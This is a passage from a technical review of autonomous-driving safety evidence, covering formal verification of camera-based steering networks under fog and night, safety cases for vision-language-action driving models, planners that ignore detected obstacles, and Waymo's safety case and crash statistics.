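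For an end-to-end network, a single property can cover the whole path from image to command, for example that the network brakes whenever the sign is too close for the car to speed up. An error in judging distance then matters only if it changes the command. The taxiing and braking proofs already did this by joining perception and control into one network before bounding the commands. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) extends the approach to controllers with no separate perception part, on four benchmark tasks. The method still needs a trained image generator in place of the camera.

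### From a lane margin to a steering limit

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used pairs of recorded images instead of a generator. They trained small networks to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 around two CARLA roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. Five times a second, each network takes one cropped camera image and outputs a steering angle. A separate controller holds the speed at 8.94 m/s (20 mph). For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

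The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, so a centred car has a margin on each side of

(3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres.

A constant steering error Δδ turns the car at a rate of (v/L)Δδ, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles (3.005 metres). The error in heading grows in proportion to time, so the sideways offset grows with the square of time:

y = v²T²Δδ/2L.

T is how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues got a T of 1.85 seconds by fitting it to the steering bias at which the car began to leave its lane in their highway laps. An error of 0.84 degrees held for that long uses up the whole margin. The network outputs steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the limit on its error is 0.0120. They kept the same value for the arterial road.

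### A line of images from clear to foggy

At each of a series of positions along the road, the researchers recorded a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same camera position. They then blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

Ghalan and colleagues did the same for night and low sun. The verifier now handles one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of independent pixels. Bound propagation gives a range that contains the steering for every s, and subtracting the steering on the clear image from that range bounds the shift that the fog causes. To keep the bounds tight, they split the range of s into 16 pieces. With four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the limit.

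A network passes if the average shift over all positions stays within 0.0120 in either direction, even when s differs from position to position. Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its worst image, but that test rejected networks that drove well.

The arterial road has 133 positions, about 14 metres apart. An average is largest when each of its terms is largest, so the verifier can find the worst strength at each position separately. This takes 133 × 16 = 2,128 bounds and a few minutes on one GPU. Driving every combination of just ten strengths per position would take 10¹³³ laps, but this comparison exaggerates the verifier's advantage, because finding the worst case doesn't require trying every combination.

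### Verdicts and driving results

Ghalan and colleagues also drove each network for three laps in each condition. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the shift is zero by definition and the certificate is meaningless.

| Road | Trained on | Condition | Largest distance from lane centre | Stayed in lane | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes | Yes |
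| Highway | Clear only | Night | Over the margin | No | No |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Over the margin | No | No |
| Highway | All four | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Night | 0.26 m | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Over the margin | No | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Over the margin | No | No |
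| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Over the margin | No | No |
| Arterial | All four | Fog | 0.59 m | Yes | No |
| Arterial | All four | Night | 0.30 m | Yes | No |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes | Yes |

No network with a certificate left its lane. The verdict matched the driving in every highway case, but this is weak evidence because Ghalan and colleagues chose the criterion and fitted T on the highway. The arterial road is a better test. There the verdict matched the driving in four of six cases and was too cautious in the other two, where the network had no certificate but stayed in its lane.

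The certificates are a poor guide to how close the car came to the edge. On the arterial road, the network trained on all four conditions was certified for low sun, although the car used its entire margin. At night the car strayed only 0.30 metres, but the network was not certified. One weakness is that the limit allows for a disturbance that uses up the full 0.668 metres, although the car already strays up to 0.40 metres in clear conditions. A limit based on the remaining 0.27 metres would be 0.0049, less than half as large.

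### Failures at intermediate strengths

For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, checking only the full-strength images would have wrongly passed both fog and low sun. The average shift at full strength was 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. The worst shifts occurred partway along the line, at 1.01 times the limit for fog of strength 0.41 and 1.87 times for low sun of strength 0.60. This is the study's best argument for bounding the whole line of images.

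Ghalan and colleagues write that these intermediate failures explain why the car left its lane on every lap, but that can't be the full explanation, because the car drove the laps at full strength, where the average shift was within the limit. The criterion therefore didn't detect the danger in the condition the car drove in, and the network was denied the certificate because of images that weren't part of the laps. The criterion also appears to have missed the danger of low sun on the highway, where the average shift was within the limit at every strength but the clear-trained network still left its lane. This is possibly because errors to the left and right cancel in the average, although either can take the car out of its lane.

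The researchers have not yet run driving tests at the intermediate strengths, so these failures are predictions. The one in fog is also marginal, because the shift would be within the limit if T were a hundredth of a second shorter.

### Two conditions driven safely without a certificate

The arterial network trained on all four conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, and no constant strength of either condition made it exceed the limit. It failed certification because the criterion allows the strength to vary from one position to the next.

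Suppose weak fog shifts the steering by +0.02 at position A and −0.01 at position B, while thick fog shifts it by −0.01 at A and +0.02 at B. With the same fog at both positions, the average shift is 0.005, well within the limit. With weak fog at A and thick fog at B, the average is 0.02. The worst combinations along the real route reached 1.18 times the limit for fog and 1.21 times for night. The network actually steers that far off on these specific image sequences, so a more precise verifier would not have helped.

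A car is unlikely to meet such a sequence, because fog along a road doesn't switch between thick and thin every 14 metres. A criterion that restricted how quickly s can change would be more realistic and might certify both cases. However, an advantage of letting s vary freely is that the worst case can set s to zero wherever the errors are to one side, so they no longer cancel errors to the other.

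These two verdicts also depend on the fitted reaction time. According to Ghalan and colleagues, every highway verdict holds over a range of T that includes 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for surprised human drivers. But at 1.5 seconds the limit would be about 50 per cent higher, and both of the worst sequences on the arterial road would fall within it.

### What the steering bound leaves out

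The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units, up to 340 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. They can be verified because the input has been reduced to a single number. If fog and sun could vary independently, splitting each into 16 pieces would give 256 pieces per position, and a third condition split the same way would raise this to 4,096.

Steering is the only learned command, and the speed is constant. The permitted steering error is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 60 mph, a more typical highway speed, it would fall from 0.84 degrees to about 0.09 degrees if T stayed the same.

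All the images come from a simulator, which rendered only the two at the ends of each line. Those in between are blends, and a half-strength blend differs from what a camera would see in fog half as dense. Suppose thick fog leaves 1 per cent of the contrast of a distant lane marking. Fog half as dense would leave 10 per cent, because contrast falls exponentially with density, but the blend leaves about 50 per cent. Ghalan and colleagues had rejected a standard formula for fog. It reproduced the look of CARLA's fog reasonably well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered version. The network's reaction to the blends could also differ from its reaction to rendered fog.

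Averaging over the whole road can hide a short, large error. If the steering were off by 7 degrees at two neighbouring positions and correct at the other 131, the average error would be an eighth of the limit. Yet a car that held that error for the 1.6 seconds between the two positions would end up about 4 metres to one side. Adding easy road to the route would lower the average further.

The bound is also limited to images from recorded positions. A car that drifts sees other images, so the bound isn't a proof about the closed loop. The proofs for taxiing followed the aircraft from state to state, whereas here the fitted T has to represent everything that happens after an error begins.

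The successful arterial network may not be typical. The researchers trained 16 more networks on all four conditions, and none met a stricter standard when driven.

### Large driving models

Most research on end-to-end driving concerns far bigger models that output a path for the next several seconds. SparseDrive, for example, has 86 million parameters and takes images from six cameras. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 papers, benchmarks and other resources in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They conclude that formal verification of such models is much less developed than benchmarking, and that most public work provides better test scores rather than guarantees. Their survey can't cover companies' private work.

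Some researchers expect practical systems to combine a learned planner with a layer that checks its proposals, and they consider where to place this "assurance boundary" a central research question. A check after planning may prevent a collision without improving the planner. Including the check in training may improve the planner but makes the whole system harder to certify.

### Safety-case patterns for models that take instructions

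Vision-language-action models add language to end-to-end driving. They take camera images and text, such as a passenger's request, and produce a path and a written explanation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable safety arguments for these models and applies them to SimLingo, a camera-based research model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

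Their method begins with a standard hazard analysis. They list nine manoeuvres, including overtaking, reversing and crossing a junction, and ask what would happen if a passenger gave a dangerous instruction during each. They also list safe events, which describe what should happen when the instruction is harmless. They then use two patterns to turn the results into an argument. The top claim in one is that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, and in the other that it accepts appropriate ones. The developer splits each claim by manoeuvre and keeps splitting until evidence supports every branch.

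The patterns address a hazard that older safety cases leave out, but they don't join the safety arguments for perception and planning. Whether "turn left now" is dangerous depends on whether a car is coming, so the claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions assumes that it perceives the road correctly. The SimLingo case treats correct processing of camera data as a separate goal from those about instructions. Yu and colleagues leave patterns for inconsistent perception and for ambiguous or hostile instructions to future work. A developer would still need something like ISCaP to connect perception errors to crashes.

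### Can intermediate outputs serve as a boundary?

Many end-to-end models output perception results. UniAD, a widely used research model, outputs detected objects, their predicted movements, a map, and an occupancy grid showing which areas vehicles will fill. A developer could write a perception contract for these outputs, which resemble a state estimate, but UniAD's planner works mainly from the model's internal features, the long lists of numbers from which the model also computes these outputs.

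The occupancy grid, a(z), and the planned path, b(z), are both functions of the features z. A proof that a(z) contains every real obstacle doesn't constrain b(z), so the car could still drive into a truck that the grid marks correctly. To show that the planned path avoids every real obstacle, the argument also needs the claim that b(z) avoids every area marked as occupied in a(z).

Experiments suggest that planners often make little use of these outputs. *MAP* (2025), which introduces a planner that relies mainly on a map, found that an earlier model planned only slightly worse without the outputs of its perception modules. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites similar results for PARA-Drive, another research model, as grounds for removing some modules to save computing time.

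*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much SparseDrive's planned path changed when each detected road user was deleted in turn. On average, road users that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence as those that could not, but in individual frames an irrelevant road user could shift the path as much as a relevant one. The audit bases relevance on the model's own detections, so it can't show what happens when the model misses something.

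### Seeing an obstacle without braking for it

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, give the clearest evidence that a model can represent a hazard correctly and still plan a path through it. They tested Alpamayo-1.5, which writes out its reasoning before planning, on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. A simple classifier could tell from the model's visual features whether the obstacle was there. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, it scored the scene with the obstacle higher 99.8 per cent of the time. Yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

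The failure persisted when the model could observe the results of its actions and replan. In 24 scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, it slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the vehicle in 13 of them. The planned speed depended mainly on the record of the car's recent motion. Deleting that record changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras.

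The written reasoning is no better as a boundary. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 per cent, but the length of the planned path changed by only 41 centimetres. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that contradictory explanations, such as an emergency stop and hard acceleration, led to almost the same path in two models. The reason appears to be that these models generate the path in parallel with the text, not from it. A safety case for these models would therefore be unsound if it cited their explanations as evidence of how they chose a path.

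Cercola and colleagues partly repaired the model without retraining it by penalising overlap with the obstacle while the model generated its path. When the penalty used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that ran into it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. At new locations, using a position decoded from the model's own features, the share fell from 65 to 11.7 per cent. The model could evidently brake, but a penalty makes a collision less likely without ruling it out.

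### Making the planner depend on the outputs

A developer can enforce the missing claim by checking each path against the reported objects and rejecting any that conflict. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a design, in which learned features connect the parts of the model, and separate outputs such as objects and road layout allow safety checks during driving. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a run-time monitor to three research models and prevented 64 per cent of their violations in simulation. A proof could cover such a check if it assumed that the reported objects are complete and accurate.

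Alternatively, the developer can replace the learned planner with a conventional one that receives only the model's outputs. The outputs then form a real interface, and assume-guarantee reasoning applies again. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested this with UniAD and 16 textbook planners in HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real drives. Nine of them scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. None of the 16 has a safety proof, but the result suggests that restoring the interface need not make driving worse. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the comparison may differ with stronger planners.

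The substitution also helps to explain crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look did not repeat the runs with the simulator's true object positions, so nobody knows how many of those 131 crashes better perception would have prevented. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn. A contract for this interface would therefore have to limit errors in predicted movement as well as in position, as the Tempe crash also showed.

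## Waymo's safety case and evidence from the whole vehicle

Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several US cities without a formal proof that their perception is correct. The company instead bases its argument for their safety on tests and reviews before each software release, which it sets out in a safety case, and on crash counts afterwards. Most of this evidence covers perception and planning together.

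### A safety case for the whole service

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explain how Waymo constructs its argument. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", which means that the remaining risk is one that society would accept. They sort hazards into three layers:

- architectural hazards, which come from the design of the vehicle and its systems, such as a blind spot between sensors;
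- behavioural hazards, which come from how the car drives, such as getting too close to other road users;
- in-service operational hazards, which come from running a taxi fleet, such as an intruder getting into a car.

Waymo then needs acceptance criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve. Some concern driving, such as the predicted crash rate compared with human drivers, or how often the car blocks traffic. Others concern the company's own work, such as whether engineers have dealt with every known bug.

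None of the twelve is specifically about perception. A tendency to miss pedestrians could appear in the argument as a hazard in the safety analysis, as a requirement the software fails, or as a poor result in a driving test. In ISCaP, an engineer can calculate the top claim from the limits below it. Waymo's argument has no such calculation, because its researchers consider a single total for all the risks "not currently achievable".

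People therefore have to weigh the results. The owner of each test method writes a report, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage or starting with part of the fleet. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event has been enough to block a release.

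Outsiders can follow this reasoning but can't check it. The 2023 paper describes methods and gives no results, and the 2025 paper leaves out the targets. To reduce bias, Waymo has one team run the tests and another write the safety case, but both teams and the reviewers work for the company.

### Testing perception and planning together

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that most directly evaluate perception and planning together. Each test puts the car in a dangerous situation caused by someone else, such as a driver running a red light. Most tests run in a simulator, which gives the driving software sensor data recorded on a test track or generated by a model of the sensors. The data include realistic noise. If noise delays the detection of a car, the planner has less time to brake, and the test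 result reflects both the delay and the lost braking time.

Waymo's benchmark is a model of a human driver called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict), who is always sober and watching the right place. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, which no human can do. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake. Waymo's car doesn't have to match NIEON in every scenario, but it must reach a minimum score in each group of similar scenarios, so good results with cars can't make up for poor ones with cyclists.

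These tests can't give a crash rate, because Kusano and colleagues don't weight the scenarios by how often they occur. Kusano and colleagues also leave sensor failures to other methods. The results apply to real driving only if the simulated sensor data cause the same perception errors as real data would. The taxiing and braking proofs had the same problem with their perception surrogates. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company checks its simulator against road driving and uses test-track runs to build and validate parts of it.

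### Crashes over 271 million miles

Waymo's latest published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human crash rate as exact, which makes little difference because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

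| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, because crash rates differ between districts.

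The comparisons with human drivers count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing the taxis with the first figure would make their crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

Another adjustment favours Waymo. An estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The researchers do not correct the other two outcomes, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

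The serious-injury figure is the most striking but also the most fragile, because it depends on three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to classify how serious a crash was, and marks the crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

The benefit also varies by type of crash. The taxis had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. The taxis had 88 front-to-rear crashes, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so it doesn't show how often the other driver ran into the taxi.

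### Independent checks and objections

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it has published the methods in a peer-reviewed journal and anyone can download the crash data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure.

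The results varied between cities. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The check also relies on mileage figures supplied by Waymo. Companies don't have to report their mileage, and the others don't provide it. IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

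*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. Its results agree with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most, but this method can't show whether the cars crash less overall.

One objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data partly address the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent lower than for the newest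 ones.

The taxis also sometimes drive empty, so fewer people could be injured in a crash. Waymo points out that crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes, and that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

A more basic criticism is that a lower crash rate isn't enough. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* makes this argument and raises legal, regulatory and ethical questions as well as technical ones. For example, a fleet could halve total injuries while injuring more pedestrians. Waymo's data rule out that problem, with 7 pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93. But they can't capture dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone, such as driving past stopped school buses. Favarò and colleagues (2025) accept that a developer needs evidence about both overall rates and single events, and one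 of the twelve criteria covers traffic rules.

### How many miles show that deaths are rare

Suppose each mile carries the same small probability p of a fatal crash, independently of the others. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If p is the probability of a fatal crash per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. After n miles without a fatal crash, a developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average for human drivers, takes 300 million miles without a fatal crash. The requirement rises to 474 million miles if there is one fatal crash, and to 630 million if there are two.

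Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. The serious-injury category includes them, so if that count is complete, there have been between zero and three fatal crashes. The 95 per cent upper limit on the fatal-crash rate is then between 1.1 and 2.9 per 100 million miles. The data show a large reduction in serious injuries but don't yet show that fatal crashes are rarer than one per 100 million miles.

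A target ten times stricter would take three billion miles. The fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need about 18 months to drive 300 million miles and 15 years to drive three billion.

The formula also assumes that the miles are independent, but the cars share their software. A flaw that appears only in flooded streets could cause several crashes on one day, and millions of dry miles beforehand would not reveal it.

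### When the software changes

The 271 million miles come from many software releases and more than one hardware version. Waymo pools them because smaller samples would give less certain results, and notes that recent miles count for more because the fleet has grown. The result is still an average over past releases, so it applies to the next release only if that release is no worse.

Suppose a release stays in service for two months and drives 34 million miles. Even without a fatal crash, those miles alone would show only that the fatal crash rate is below about one per 11 million miles. If the release doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes, the expected number in that time would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and there would be a nearly even chance of seeing none. A doubling of all injury crashes would be much easier to notice, because the expected number would rise from 23 to 45. But an update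 can make a rare, severe failure more likely without changing the rate of minor crashes.

Waymo therefore relies on its safety case for new releases. According to the 2025 paper, reviewers combine tests of the new release with whatever road data from earlier releases is still relevant to its behaviour. They compare the new release's predicted crash performance with that of earlier releases and trace any change to specific engineering work. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo has to finish the collision avoidance tests within several weeks. Waymo then releases the new software to the fleet in phases, while staff check whether it performs as predicted.

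Deciding which old data still count as evidence is the difficult step. It is easier after a change to a single driving rule than after retraining a perception network, because retraining can change the network's outputs on images that nobody has rechecked. As with a new planner, old recordings help only for the situations they include.

### Road data compared with proofs

Road data include the effects of real cameras, dirty lenses, worn brakes and every interaction between perception and planning. They require no perception surrogate or limit on the network's errors. For the streets where Waymo already operates, its crash record is much stronger evidence of safety than any of the proofs about vision-based systems, which mostly concern simple simulated scenes.

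But a proof can cover states that no car has encountered, and a developer can complete it before anyone is exposed to the risk. Crash data arrive only afterward, and they don't show which component is responsible, so a better planner could hide a decline in perception.

They also do not guarantee anything about a new city. Waymo (2025) at first left Atlanta out of its comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there. The latest comparison includes Atlanta and reports no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, a reduction of 100 per cent. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over that distance, and would have had none about 15 per cent of the time, so this result could easily be luck. The data also lack snow, because none of these cities gets much of it. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already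 mapped.

Waymo uses simulation and component tests to try to fill some of these gaps. Simulation can expose a new release to thousands of rare situations before it carries passengers. In one study, Waymo ran its driving software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Component tests cover hardware faults that are too rare to wait for on the road. For example, they check that the car can still stop safely after part of its braking system fails.

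Both kinds of test cover only situations that engineers have thought of or recorded. Waymo's reviewers judge how many dangerous scenarios remain unknown by how often new ones turn up. A falling rate is good evidence about familiar streets, but the rate could rise again when the cars enter a new city or drive in snow.
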